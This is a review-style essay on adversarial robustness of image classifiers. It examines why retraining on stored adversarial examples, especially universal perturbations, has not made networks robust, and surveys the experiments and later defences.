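# Why retraining on a finite set of adversarial examples has not made neural networks robust

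## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has altered slightly so that a neural network gets them wrong, although the correct label has not changed. The best-known cases are photographs with an added pattern too faint for people to notice, which can make a network label a picture of something else as an ostrich. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named these inputs in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and constructed one from every image they tried, on every network they studied.

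An obvious remedy is to add the altered images, correctly labelled, to the training data and train again. In *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016, usually cited by its 2017 conference date), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues did this repeatedly with one image network, and each time they found a new alteration that fooled the retrained network. Surveys have since cited the result as showing that attackers can always defeat adversarially trained networks again. That statement combines several different claims, and telling them apart requires some terminology.

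### Classifiers, distances and margins

A classifier is a function that takes an input x and returns one of a fixed set of labels. For an image, x is a list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel. A neural network computes a score for every label, converts the scores into probabilities and predicts the label with the highest probability. Training adjusts the network's weights, the internal numbers that determine the scores, to lower a loss. The usual loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. It is zero when that probability is 1 and grows as the probability falls. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which two labels tie for the highest probability.

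Training computes how the loss changes with the weights. An attacker who knows the weights can hold them fixed and compute how the loss changes with the input image, then shift the image in the direction that raises the loss. Katzir and Elovici (2019), in *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn*, point out how similar the two calculations are. The simplest attack of this kind, the fast gradient sign method, moves every colour value up or down by the same small amount, in whichever direction raises the loss.

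Calling a change small requires a measure of distance. The ℓ∞ norm of a change is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 norm is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ε-ball around an input x is the set of all inputs within distance ε of x under the chosen norm.

Each image in the widely used CIFAR-10 collection is a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels, stored as 3,072 values between 0 and 255. Experiments commonly let an attacker change each value by at most 8. If the values are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, this limit defines an ℓ∞ ball with ε of about 0.031. Changing every value by the full amount gives a change with an ℓ2 length of about 1.74. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 gives an ℓ2 length of only 1 but is about 32 times the ℓ∞ limit, so which of the two changes is smaller depends on the norm. Even this small ball contains about 10^3780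 different digital images, since each value can take any of 17 settings.

A made-up classifier shows why changing each value by 8/255 can be enough to change the answer. Suppose it multiplies each of the 3,072 values by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, adds the results and a constant, and answers "cat" if the total is positive and "dog" if not. A photograph of a cat scores 0.5. The attacker lowers every value that has a positive weight by 8/255 and raises all the others by the same amount. Each change lowers the score by only 0.0003, but together they lower it by 0.96, to −0.46, and the answer becomes "dog". Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and would typically move the score by about 0.02. Real networks are not this simple, but Szegedy and colleagues saw the same contrast on handwritten digits. Adversarial changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero,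 whereas random noise strong enough to make the digits hardly readable left 51% of them correctly classified.

The margin of an input is its distance from the nearest decision boundary. In the cat example, the ℓ∞ margin is 0.5 divided by 30.72, the sum of the absolute values of the weights, or a little over 4 out of 255. The 30.72 is the Lipschitz constant of the score, a bound on how fast the score can change as the input changes. With this bound, one can prove that no change of 4 out of 255, however it is chosen, will switch the classification from cat to dog. Researchers call such a proof for a given input certified robustness.

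The exact constant is hard to compute for a deep network, but Szegedy and colleagues showed how to bound it by multiplying the bounds for each layer. For AlexNet, a well-known image network of the time, their bounds for the eight layers with weights range from 2.75 to 11, and the product is close to 800,000, which is so loose that it rules out almost nothing. They noted that a sufficiently small bound guarantees that there are no adversarial examples, but a large bound does not mean that they exist.

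The cat also shows why calling a network "robust" has no definite meaning by itself. The same picture is provably safe against changes of up to 4 out of 255, but an attack succeeds at 8. A threat model specifies which changes an attacker may make and what the attacker knows. The attacker knows the network's weights in a white-box attack but not in a black-box attack. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the particular defence being tested.

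The literature often uses two measures of success. The first, robust accuracy, is the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly under the attack used. It is an upper estimate of true robustness because a better attack might find more errors. The second, the fooling rate, applies to universal perturbations, the subject of the 2016 paper. A universal perturbation is one fixed pattern that changes a network's predicted label on most images it is added to. The fooling rate is the share of images whose predicted label changes, including images the network had already misclassified.

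### Stored examples and fresh examples

The literature uses "adversarial training" for two procedures that ask quite different things of a network.

One of them is retraining on a stored set. Katzir and Elovici describe adversarial training as training a network on normal data, generating adversarial examples, adding them to the training data, and fine-tuning. The examples record where the old network went wrong. Fine-tuning changes the weights, which moves the boundary, and the attacker can then compute new examples against the updated network. The training loss doesn't cover the rest of the ε-ball around each image. In the extreme case, a flexible enough network could memorise the altered cat and change nothing else. An attacker who then altered only nine tenths of the values would still push the score down by 0.87 and get "dog" again. Real networks generalise more than that, and how much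 more has to be found by experiment.

The other procedure, which best deserves the name adversarial training, computes new adversarial examples against the current weights at every training step, rather than working from a fixed list. It then updates the weights to lower the loss on those examples, so the examples change as the decision boundary moves. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy made this feasible with the fast gradient sign method, introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). Until then, each example had required its own lengthy optimisation, which they judged impractical inside a training loop. *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (2017) describes the examples as "chosen to fool the current version of the model". Later versions search each ε-ball for the worst example they can find before every update.

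The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) also defines adversarial training by fresh examples, and it gives the loss. With m training examples, of which k are adversarial, the algorithm minimises

(sum of losses on clean examples + λ × sum of losses on adversarial examples) / (m − k + λk),

where λ sets how heavily the adversarial ones count. The survey recommends making half the examples adversarial.

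Both procedures use a finite number of examples. A hundred passes over CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, with one fresh example per image each time, produce five million examples. The procedures differ in which version of the network each example was aimed at. The finite training set also matters, because even fresh examples lie close to training images. *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack* (2019) reports that adversarially trained networks remain vulnerable to adversarial changes to legitimate images that lie far from all the training data, even when the networks classify the unaltered images correctly.

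Some procedures fall between retraining on a fixed set and adversarial training. Szegedy and colleagues kept a pool of adversarial examples, mixed it into the training data throughout, and continuously replaced a random part of it with new ones. Their small digit network reached a test error below 1.2%, against 1.6% with a standard penalty on large weights alone. The test used ordinary digits, so it doesn't show how well the network would have withstood a new attack. Retraining in rounds is also an intermediate case, and it comes closer to adversarial training the more often one recomputes the stored set.

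Published definitions of "adversarial training" can be loose enough to cover both procedures. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) uses the term for "injecting adversarial examples into the training set". *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (Akhtar and Mian, 2018), an early and wide-ranging survey, defines it as training on adversarial images as well as clean ones.

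### How the claim travelled

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed a small pool of universal perturbations, then fine-tuned one network on images with these perturbations added. The fooling rate of a newly computed perturbation fell from 93.7% to 76.2%, and further rounds brought no additional gain. The researchers called this a mild improvement in robustness and wrote that their "simple solution does not fully immune against small universal perturbations".

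Akhtar and Mian discuss the finding in their survey under the heading of brute-force adversarial training. They report a general consensus that such training makes networks more robust, provided that the attacks used in it are strong and the network is expressive enough. They add that, as the earlier paper showed, effective adversarial examples "can again be computed for already adversarially trained networks". This is accurate by their own broad definition, but it omits that the perturbations were universal, that the training examples came from a stored pool, and that the experiment involved a single network. A reader who takes "adversarially trained" in the narrower sense will therefore attribute to the 2016 paper a result it does not contain. Elsewhere in the survey, Akhtar and Mian report that a defence based on fresh examples achieved 45% accuracy on CIFAR images under attacks of up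 to 8 out of 255, which is considerable but incomplete protection.

Not every survey of the period repeated the claim. In its section on adversarial training, *Adversarial Examples* calls the method the most secure of the known defences and objects instead that the trained network stays vulnerable to examples computed on other networks. Katzir and Elovici, however, cite the universal-perturbation paper for the statement that it is "fairly easy" to construct adversarial examples against a network already trained to cope with some. The word "some" keeps their statement close to the original finding, but they added "fairly easy" themselves.

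Later versions of the claim are stronger. The survey *Adversarial Attack and Defense* states that research "has proved" that even the best defence "will be broken by an endless stream of adversarial attack technologies". A record of broken defences, however long, can support this prediction about all defences but cannot prove it.

Echeberria-Barrio, Gil-Lerchundi and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Deep Learning defenses Against Adversarial Examples Through Visualizations*, call adversarial training "a never-ending defense", an endless cycle of attack and defence. They tested retraining on a stored set, using breast-tissue images. The retrained network resisted 90% of the "known" adversarial examples, computed before the defence was in place, but "new" ones, computed afterwards, were easy to find. This is good evidence about stored sets, but it doesn't test training on fresh examples,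 which the phrase "a never-ending defense" also seems to cover. Retraining on the output of a particular attack is still current practice. *Attack logics, not outputs* (2026) compares networks retrained on examples from different attacks, and attributes one group's better performance than the others on its own attack's examples to having seen such examples in training.

### An observation and two readings

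The most modest claim is that particular networks, retrained on particular stored sets for a limited number of rounds, were still fooled by newly computed attacks. A sound experiment is enough to establish this, but the experimenter has to recompute the attack against the retrained network, under the same limit as before, and report the success rate before and after retraining. Testing on the old examples alone would show only whether the network had learned them. It also helps to compare the retrained network with one given the same amount of extra training without adversarial examples, since extra training alone might change the result. The result in one case may not hold in others. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014), retraining on unrecognisable computer-generated images failed to protect a network that classified digits but made one that classified photographs noticeably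 harder to fool.

The practical reading is that no stored set of adversarial examples that anyone could build is large enough to make a network robust with known training methods. What counts as robust depends on the threat model and a target, such as 90% robust accuracy at a perturbation size of 8/255. Supporting this reading requires measuring how robustness under strong adaptive attacks changes as the stored set grows, and giving some reason to believe that the trend continues beyond the largest set tried. A theorem could provide that reason if it proved a lower bound on the number of examples needed and its assumptions fitted real data and real training. A single network that met the target after training on a stored set somebody had actually built would refute the reading. Because the reading is limited to known training methods, a new method could also overturn it without any more examples.

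On the strict reading, any network trained on any finite set of examples still has adversarial examples. Experiments can't establish this for every set and every network, so it needs a mathematical proof that specifies the threat model, the kind of network and what "trained on" means. One counterexample would refute it, but that also needs a proof, because a better attack might succeed where others failed. The answer also depends on which inputs count. A network with 99% robust accuracy still has adversarial examples in the remaining 1%, and a network could be robust around every training image but vulnerable around images that nobody collected.

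Something like the strict reading has existed from the beginning. Szegedy and colleagues suggested, as a possible explanation, that adversarial examples are extremely improbable yet dense, "much like the rational numbers", so that one lies near virtually every test image. This cannot be literally true for a network with a finite Lipschitz constant. If such a network scores an image's correct label above the runner-up by any margin, some ball around the image, perhaps a very small one, contains no errors. Errors could still lie within a distance too small for people to notice, so anyone proving the strict reading has to specify for which ε it holds.

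## The 2017 retraining experiment on universal perturbations, and the replies to it

Universal perturbations are convenient for an attacker, who can compute one pattern in advance and add it to any new image. Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018), in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, cite a physical version of the attack in which a semi-transparent sticker on a camera in effect adds the same pattern to every picture the camera takes.

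A universal perturbation has to work on most images, so it can't exploit the details of any one of them and usually has to be larger than a perturbation made for a single image. Experiments on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, commonly allow universal perturbations of up to 10 out of 255 per colour value. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Adversarial Training*, note that changes of 2 are often enough when the attacker tailors them to each image. A network that withstands every change within some limit also withstands the universal ones, but a network that resists universal perturbations can still be easy to fool with changes tailored to each image. The 2017 retraining therefore failed against the weaker kind of attack, and most of the replies to it succeeded only against that kind.

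### Computing a universal perturbation

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call a vector v universal if it satisfies two constraints:

‖v‖ ≤ ξ and P(k(x + v) ≠ k(x)) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here k(x) is the label the network predicts for x, a randomly drawn natural image. The first constraint limits the size of the pattern to ξ in the chosen norm. The second requires a fooling rate of at least 1 − δ, which is 80% when δ = 0.2. They set ξ to 10 out of 255 for the ℓ∞ norm and to 2,000 for the ℓ2 norm, where 2,000 is about 4% of the length of an average image.

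Their algorithm builds v up from a sample of images, 10,000 in the main experiments. It starts with v = 0 and takes the images one at a time:

1. Add the current v to the image. If the predicted label changes, move on to the next image.
2. If it doesn't, find the smallest extra push, by ℓ2 length, that carries the altered image across the decision boundary.
3. Add this push to v, then project the result back onto the ball of size ξ, which means replacing it with the nearest vector that respects the limit.

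For the ℓ∞ norm, projection clips each entry of v to the limit. If the limit is 10, an entry is at 8 and the push adds 5, the entry becomes 10 instead of 13. After each pass through the sample, the algorithm measures the fooling rate and stops if it has reached the target. It may need several passes, because a push that fools one image can undo the effect on an earlier one. Shafahi and colleagues point out that the process is not guaranteed to converge. Taking the images in a different order produces a different perturbation, so the algorithm can find many perturbations for the same network.

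The fooling rates for six well-known networks ranged from 77.8% to 93.7% on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, with ξ = 10. Even a pattern computed from only 500 images, fewer than one per class, fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of new images. The patterns also carried over between networks. One computed on VGG-19 fooled each of the other five more than half the time.

### The retraining experiment

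Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues retrained VGG-F, a small eight-layer network and the most vulnerable of the six at ξ = 10. They computed ten universal perturbations, then trained the network for five extra epochs (passes through the training set). Each training image had a 0.5 probability of receiving one of the ten perturbations, picked at random. When they ran the algorithm again on the fine-tuned network, still with ξ = 10, the fooling rate was 76.2%, down from 93.7%.

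They repeated the procedure, computing ten new perturbations against the fine-tuned network and training it for five more epochs. The fooling rate was then 80.0%, and further repetitions never brought it below 76.2%. The fine-tuning also slightly raised the error rate on unaltered images, perhaps because the network had overfitted to the perturbed ones.

The undefended VGG-16, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet had fooling rates of about 78%, so retraining had brought the most fragile network in the study to roughly their level.

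According to a footnote that summaries of the experiment tend to leave out, the researchers fixed only the direction of each stored perturbation and adapted its size to the image. They trained on x + αv, where x is the image, v is the stored perturbation and α is the smallest factor at which the perturbation fools the classifier. They found this less prone to overfitting than adding v at full strength. Full-strength perturbations fooled the original network on more than nine images in ten, so α must have started at 1 or below for nearly all training images. The network therefore trained mostly on weaker perturbations than those used in the later test. The researchers don't specify whether they recomputed α as the weights changed. If they did, they stored only ten directions, and the experiment was slightly closer to adversarial training than the usual description suggests.

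The experiment is small, given how heavily later writers have relied on it. It covers one architecture, ten perturbations at a time and five epochs per round. Each fooling rate comes from a single new perturbation, so the difference between 76.2% and 80.0% may be noise. The experiment has no comparison network trained for five extra epochs on clean images alone. In the later rounds the new pool apparently replaced the old one, so the network may have lost some of its resistance to the first ten perturbations while training on the next ten.

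Mummadi and colleagues nevertheless found the same basic result when they repeated the procedure on the small CIFAR-10 images with a different network, ResNet20. They ran five rounds, each with ten perturbations and five epochs of training, and concluded that methods of this type improve robustness slightly but "not to a satisfying level".

### Why ten directions may be too few

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues explain universal perturbations by the geometry of the decision boundary. For each image they computed the smallest change that alters the label. This change is perpendicular to the boundary, so its direction is the boundary's normal near that image. They scaled the normals for many images to length 1, made them the columns of a matrix and computed its singular values. Each singular value measures how much one of a set of perpendicular directions contributes to the normals. In a linear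 classifier with two labels, all the normals are parallel and one direction accounts for them all, while random normals would require a very large number of directions. For the network CaffeNet, the singular values fell off quickly, which suggests that most normals lie close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the input's roughly 150,000.

To test this, they drew a random vector of ℓ2 length 2,000 from the subspace spanned by the 100 leading directions. It fooled the network on nearly 38% of images not used to compute the subspace. A random vector of the same length from the whole input space fooled it on only 10%. The algorithm, which searches for a good direction instead of drawing one at random, reached 85%.

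A rough calculation shows why the subspace makes such a difference. The paper's figures imply that a typical image lies about 50 units from the boundary. A random vector of length 2,000 in the full 150,000-dimensional space extends only about 5 units along any particular normal. In a 100-dimensional subspace that contains the normal, it extends about 200 units. Half of such vectors point away from the boundary and some of the rest fall short of it, so a random vector from the subspace should fool about 40% of images, close to the 38% observed. The match is partly luck, since real normals lie only partly in the subspace and real boundaries curve.

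This may explain why retraining failed, but the 2017 paper doesn't test that inference. Five perturbations computed for GoogLeNet had normalised inner products of at most 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. If the ten perturbations in the VGG-F pool were similarly spread out, they covered about ten dimensions. Suppose the vulnerable subspace has 100 dimensions, all equally useful to an attacker. A typical vector in it would keep about 95% of its length after losing its components along the ten stored directions, so an attacker could avoid all ten with almost no loss of effectiveness.

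Akhtar, Liu and Mian (2017) provide further support with data they prepared for their own defence in *Defense against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*. They computed 25 perturbations in each norm for each of three networks, including VGG-F. Every perturbation had a fooling rate of at least 80%, and no two in the same norm had an inner product above 0.15. If no inner product was below −0.15 either, each set of 25 spans at least 17 dimensions, so it cannot lie in the span of only ten directions.

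This evidence doesn't rule out a network learning something general from ten examples. The measurements also come from different networks, and the 2017 study didn't compare the new perturbation with the ten in the pool. The new perturbation may have exploited an old weakness that the pool had missed, or the fine-tuning may have created a new one. Mummadi and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that the network probably overfits to perturbations that stay fixed during training. This is compatible with the geometric account and suggests changing the perturbations throughout training.

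### Keeping every old perturbation

*Playing the Game of Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Pérolat, Malinowski and colleagues, 2018) lets the stored set grow. It describes training as a game between a classifier and a "conman" who designs perturbations. The method is based on fictitious play, a procedure from game theory in which each player responds to the average of the opponent's past moves. In the full version, the conman looks for the perturbation that does the most damage on average to all past classifiers, while the classifier trains on all past perturbations.

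Storing every past classifier would take too much memory, so they keep one network and store the perturbations, each of which takes up no more space than one image. They train the network for several thousand steps on a mixture of the clean data and all the perturbations so far, giving older perturbations more weight. Then they compute a new universal perturbation against the current network, add it to the collection and repeat.

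They always tested the network on the newest perturbation before adding it to the training data. On CIFAR-100, a 100-class relative of CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8 out of 255, accuracy under attack almost matched accuracy on clean images. On CIFAR-10 they allowed changes of 16, and only fictitious play gave any robustness. Of all the replies, this comes closest to a counterexample to the 2017 result, because the network trained on stored perturbations and withstood a new one. Unlike in the 2017 recipe, the researchers kept every perturbation and continued for dozens of rounds.

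In a later comparison, Mummadi and colleagues ran a version of fictitious play for 45 rounds and found that every form of adversarial training they tried, including the ordinary kind with a separate perturbation for each image, gave a better combination of accuracy and robustness. They didn't copy the original set-up exactly, but they report a similar trade-off to the one in the original plots. The two groups also got different results from ordinary adversarial training. It gave Pérolat and colleagues no robustness on CIFAR-10, which they attribute to the large perturbations. But Mummadi and colleagues trained networks on per-image perturbations of between 8 and 18, and the universal perturbations needed to make these networks misclassify 75% of images all had a size of about 39 or more. The failure at 16 therefore looks specific to Pérolat and colleagues' set-up.

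### Changing the perturbation during training

Pérolat and colleagues had ruled out computing a new universal perturbation for every batch of training images because it would take too long. Shafahi and colleagues' method, universal adversarial training, saves time by updating a single perturbation throughout training. At each step, it adjusts the weights to lower the loss on a batch of images with the perturbation added, then moves the perturbation one step in the direction that raises the loss and clips it to the size limit. Training takes about twice as long as usual.

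They also built a stronger attack to test the result. It directly raises the average loss over many images, but caps the loss on each one so that a single very confident mistake can't dominate the average. After ten passes through the same 5,000 images, it cut VGG-16's accuracy on ImageNet to 22.5%, compared with 36.0% for the 2017 algorithm.

They compared several ways of training the same type of network on CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8 out of 255. PGD (projected gradient descent) is an attack that takes many small gradient steps for each image.

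| Training | Accuracy on clean images | Under a universal perturbation | Under a per-image PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 9.2% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, one-step attack per image | 91.4% | 51.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, PGD attack per image | 87.3% | 86.1% | 45.8% |
| Universal adversarial | 93.5% | 91.8% | 17.2% |

The universally trained network lost less than two percentage points of accuracy to a universal perturbation computed against it. The last column shows that this robustness gives little protection against an attacker who can tailor the change to each image.

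Their AlexNet experiment is the closest match to the 2017 one because it used a network of similar size, the same photographs and the same perturbation limit of 10. Universal perturbations reduced an ordinary AlexNet's accuracy from 56.4% to 3.9%. After universal adversarial training, its accuracy was 49.5% on clean images and 42.0% under a new attack. The retrained VGG-F of 2017 kept its original label, right or wrong, on only 23.8% of images, so its accuracy under attack can hardly have been much higher. ResNet-101, a larger network, reached 74.4% under attack after the training, compared with 7.2% without it.

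Mummadi and colleagues doubted that a perturbation updated one step at a time could keep up with the changing weights. Their alternative, shared adversarial training, splits each batch of images into groups and uses a short PGD attack to compute one new perturbation for each group. With groups of one image, this is ordinary adversarial training. Larger groups make the perturbation more like a universal one, without extra computation.

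The mathematical justification is an inequality. Let the risk be the highest average loss that an attacker can cause within the limit. An attacker who may choose a separate pattern for every image could always choose the same one each time, so

risk from one pattern for all images ≤ risk from one pattern per group ≤ risk from one pattern per image.

Ordinary adversarial training reduces the quantity on the right, which may be far above the one on the left. Training on groups reduces a closer upper bound on the left-hand quantity, so it sacrifices less accuracy to protect against attacks that are impossible with a universal perturbation. The argument depends on the training attack finding nearly the worst pattern for each group.

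To measure robustness, they searched for the smallest perturbation, by ℓ∞ size, that made a network misclassify 75% of images. For an undefended CIFAR-10 network, that size was 14.9 out of 255. Groups of 64 raised it to 22.7 with no loss of accuracy, and to 44.1 when they let accuracy fall from 93% to 90%. On 200 classes of ImageNet, it rose from 8.4 to 25.6, while accuracy fell by about five points. Universal perturbations still exist for these networks, but they are plainly visible. For the most robust CIFAR-10 networks, the pattern hides the object so well that a person couldn't name it either, so the result is no longer an adversarial example.

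Improving protection against one kind of attack can weaken protection against the other. On the task of labelling every pixel of a street scene, shared training made networks robust to larger universal perturbations than ordinary adversarial training did (111.7 compared with 62.5), but only to smaller per-image ones (5.9 compared with 11). Mummadi and colleagues suggest that a universal perturbation can only add misleading structure to an image, while a per-image one can also erase existing structure, and that shared training makes a network robust only to added structure.

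### Cleaning the image first

Akhtar and colleagues trained a second network to remove perturbations from images before they reach the unchanged classifier. Based on what this network removes, a separate detector selects whether the classifier receives the cleaned image or the original.

They trained the rectifier on 20 of the 25 perturbations they had computed for each norm and kept 5 for testing. Computing hundreds more would have taken too long, so they made synthetic ones by adding together random positive multiples of the 20, which brought the total to 250. On a test set in which half the images carried an unseen ℓ∞ perturbation, the defended GoogLeNet kept 96.4% of its clean accuracy and VGG-F kept 92.2%. These figures overstate how well the defense worked on perturbed images, because the other half of the test set was clean. For VGG-F, accuracy on the perturbed half could have been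 as low as 84% of normal.

Even so, a finite stored set generalised well to perturbations outside it. But Akhtar and colleagues computed the test perturbations against the original classifier, not the classifier and rectifier together. They acknowledge that an attacker who knew the rectifier could mount a stronger attack, and they recommend keeping it secret. They add that their detector would catch stronger perturbations more easily. In the 2017 experiment, the weakness appeared only when the attacker recomputed the perturbation against the retrained network, and this evaluation omits the equivalent step.

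### Results since 2024

None of the figures so far for defended networks comes with a proof. *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* (Xu and Singh, 2024) introduced the first training method aimed at proofs for universal perturbations. A pattern is only universal if it fools the network on several images, so the method trains the network on each image with perturbations that work on the other images in the batch, and leaves out the one that works best on that image. This preserves accuracy, because the network doesn't have to resist changes that would fool it on one image only. Networks trained this way reached a certified accuracy of 35.62% under universal perturbations, compared with 1.51% for earlier universal adversarial training. The 1.51% means that almost nothing can be proved about the robustness of those earlier networks, though attacks on them may still fail.

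*Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Sun, Sun and Zhao, 2025) presents the strongest recent defence that fine-tunes an existing network. It reports that universal perturbations concentrate the activity in a network's deeper layers in a few neurons, which lowers the activity's entropy, a measure of how evenly it is spread. The method alters each of a set of clean images, at most 5% of the training set, to lower this entropy as far as possible within the limit. It then trains the network to classify the altered images correctly, without ever computing a universal perturbation.

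They tested targeted attacks, which succeed only if the network predicts a label the attacker chose in advance. The repair reduced the average success rate of the old perturbations on seven networks from 79.4% to 2.8%. They then recomputed the attack against six of the repaired networks, using the same settings. The new success rates ranged from 5.8% to 40.9% and averaged 23.6%, compared with an average of about 80% before the repair. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, accuracy was 48.0% under the new perturbations, compared with 13.4% for the unrepaired network and about 71% on clean images.

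Sun and colleagues understate the recomputed success rate by calling it very low, since an attacker can steer the network to a chosen label four times in ten. In another test they also let the attacker control the entropy, and the success rate stayed below 1%. But those perturbations were evidently computed against the unrepaired network. With the entropy control switched off, the attack is the same as the standard one, yet it succeeded only 0.1% of the time in this test, compared with 11.5% when it was recomputed against the repaired network. An attack that both controls the entropy and targets the repaired network might succeed more often than either.

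In the same study, Sun and colleagues also tested a newer method similar to the 2017 one. They fine-tuned six networks on ten stored perturbations, giving each clean image a 50% chance of receiving one, as in 2017, and even told the defender which label the attacker was aiming for. Targeted attacks still succeeded 22.3% of the time, compared with less than 3% against their own defense.

Attacks have improved too, so the robustness figures from 2018 may be somewhat too high. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (2025) reports higher fooling rates than earlier methods on all five ImageNet networks tested. In *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* (2026), one pattern computed on GoogLeNet alone cut the accuracy of GoogLeNet by 29.2%, ResNet-50 by 45.2% and a vision transformer by 22.9%. None of those networks had a defence.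 Against a robust ImageNet network, the attack in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) made the attacker's chosen label the top prediction for only 5.9% of images, although that was more than any rival attack achieved. The attack computes its pattern on a different, publicly available model, so an attacker with access to the network's weights would probably do better.

The narrow finding of 2017 still stands. None of these studies shows that a pool of ten stored universal perturbations protects a network against a newly computed one, and the reruns on other networks were also disappointing. But the broader idea that retraining can do little about universal perturbations is wrong. The 2025 repair cut the success of recomputed attacks by more than two thirds using a small fraction of the training data, and universal adversarial training had already done comparably well in 2018. Both methods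 keep computing new perturbations against the current weights. Fictitious play is the only successful reply that relies on stored perturbations, and it adds a new one in every round.

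## Other experiments that retrain on a stored set of attacks

Several other groups have retrained networks on their own failures, using attacks quite different from universal perturbations. One target was a program that plays the board game Go. Retraining sometimes helped a lot at first and sometimes not at all, depending on which attacks were stored and how the researchers measured the result. But newly computed attacks nearly always succeeded against the retrained network.

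### Fooling images as an extra class

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune produced images that look like abstract patterns to people but that a network labels with near certainty as objects such as a starfish. For each class, their algorithm stores the image that has so far received the network's highest confidence. It makes random changes to a copy of a stored image and keeps the new version for any class in which it raises that confidence. In the retraining experiments, the algorithm changes a small function that computes each pixel's colour from its position, so the images are smooth, regular patterns.

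These fooling images don't fit the definition of adversarial examples used so far. The algorithm doesn't start from a photograph, so there is no ε-ball, and none of the network's labels is correct. The attacker may submit any image, and the network has to reject any that belong to no known class. Nguyen and colleagues therefore retrained with an additional class for fooling images.

They first tried this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images. They added 6,000 fooling images as an eleventh class and trained a new network on the enlarged set. They then evolved images to fool that network, added 1,000 of them to the set, and repeated the process until they had fifteen networks. They kept every old image, so the extra class eventually held 19,000 images, about a quarter of the training data. The networks' median confidence in newly evolved images was 99.99%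 for the first and 99.15% for the fifteenth. It dropped to 72.5% for the fourth network, which would have looked like progress if they had stopped there, and to 76.1% for the seventh, but each time it was back above 97% one round later.

On ImageNet, a single round of retraining made a large difference. The researchers added 9,000 fooling images as a 1,001st class and trained a new AlexNet, which took about ten days. Median confidence in newly evolved images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%, while the error rate on ordinary photographs stayed at 42.6%. The 9,000 images were less than 1% of the training data, but the new class had about seven times as many images as any other. Without this imbalance, the retraining didn't prevent fooling.

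Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the evolved patterns are easier to tell apart from photographs than from handwritten digits. To check what the retrained ImageNet network had learned, they showed it 70 images that people had bred with the same kind of pattern generator until they resembled real objects. The network put 45 of them in the fooling class, though it had never seen images like them. It had apparently learned to recognise the generator's style, and the new attack had to use the same generator. They also describe two other ways of making fooling images, mutating individual pixels and following the gradient, but used neither in the retraining experiments. The ImageNet result is therefore good evidence that a stored set can protect against new attacks from the same source, but little evidence about whether it protects against attacks from another.

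### Which examples go into the set

Some of the researchers behind the 2017 experiment had already had more success with perturbations made for individual images. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, introduced an attack that looks for the smallest change, by ℓ2 length, that alters an image's label. For a linear classifier that computes f(x) = w·x + b and decides by the sign, this change has an exact formula:

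r = −f(x) w / ‖w‖².

DeepFool moves the image straight to the decision boundary. Because a deep network's boundary is curved, DeepFool treats it as flat near the image, takes the step that would reach this flat boundary, and repeats from the new point until the label changes. This usually takes fewer than three steps. To measure a network's robustness, the researchers divided the length of each perturbation by the length of the image and averaged the results over the test set.

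The DeepFool paper reports fine-tuning four small networks, two on MNIST and two on CIFAR-10. Each network trained for five extra epochs on a single set of adversarial examples computed for it beforehand, and on nothing else. Robustness, measured by running DeepFool again on the fine-tuned networks, rose by 50% on MNIST and by about 40% for one of the CIFAR-10 networks.

These gains look better than the 2017 result partly because they measure a different quantity, the average size of the perturbation DeepFool needs to change the label. For that CIFAR-10 network, the average was 2.3% of the image's length before fine-tuning, so a 40% increase brings it to about 3.2%. If the researchers had instead set a limit of 5% and counted how many images could be altered within it to fool the network, the same network might have seemed hardly better than before.

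Fine-tuning on examples from the fast gradient sign method, by contrast, could leave a network less robust than before. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attribute this to the size of the perturbations. They had set the method's strength to the smallest value that fooled the network on 90% of images, which is far more than most images need. On one MNIST network, the resulting perturbations were on average as long as the images and five times as long as DeepFool's. Some of the altered digits may have been unrecognisable even to people, in which case the network was learning from wrong labels.

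To test this explanation, they doubled and tripled the DeepFool perturbations before fine-tuning, and the resulting network became less robust. Accuracy on clean images followed the same pattern. After one epoch on fast-gradient examples, the four networks had test errors between 4.4% and 28.6%, all well above those of networks given an extra epoch on clean images. After one epoch on DeepFool examples, three of the four had slightly lower errors than the networks given the extra clean epoch. The 2017 experiment avoided oversized perturbations by shrinking each stored one to the smallest size that fooled the network.

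Measured robustness also depends on the attack used to measure it. When the researchers fine-tuned a network on fast-gradient examples and measured its robustness with the same method, they overestimated the improvement and missed an initial drop in robustness that DeepFool detected.

The breast-tissue study by Echeberria-Barrio and colleagues, which also compared retraining with other defences, shows more starkly how results on stored examples can mislead. Retraining had the highest success rate against known adversarial examples, at 90%. Two defences that pass the data through an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it to remove noise, blocked 60.4% and 70.5%. A fourth defence detects the series of similar queries that an attacker makes while constructing an example. It caught none of the known examples, because they require no further queries. Against new examples,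 the order was reversed. The fourth defence detected 99.5% of attempts to make them, and some of those that fooled the autoencoder versions needed changes large enough for people to notice, but retraining offered no protection.

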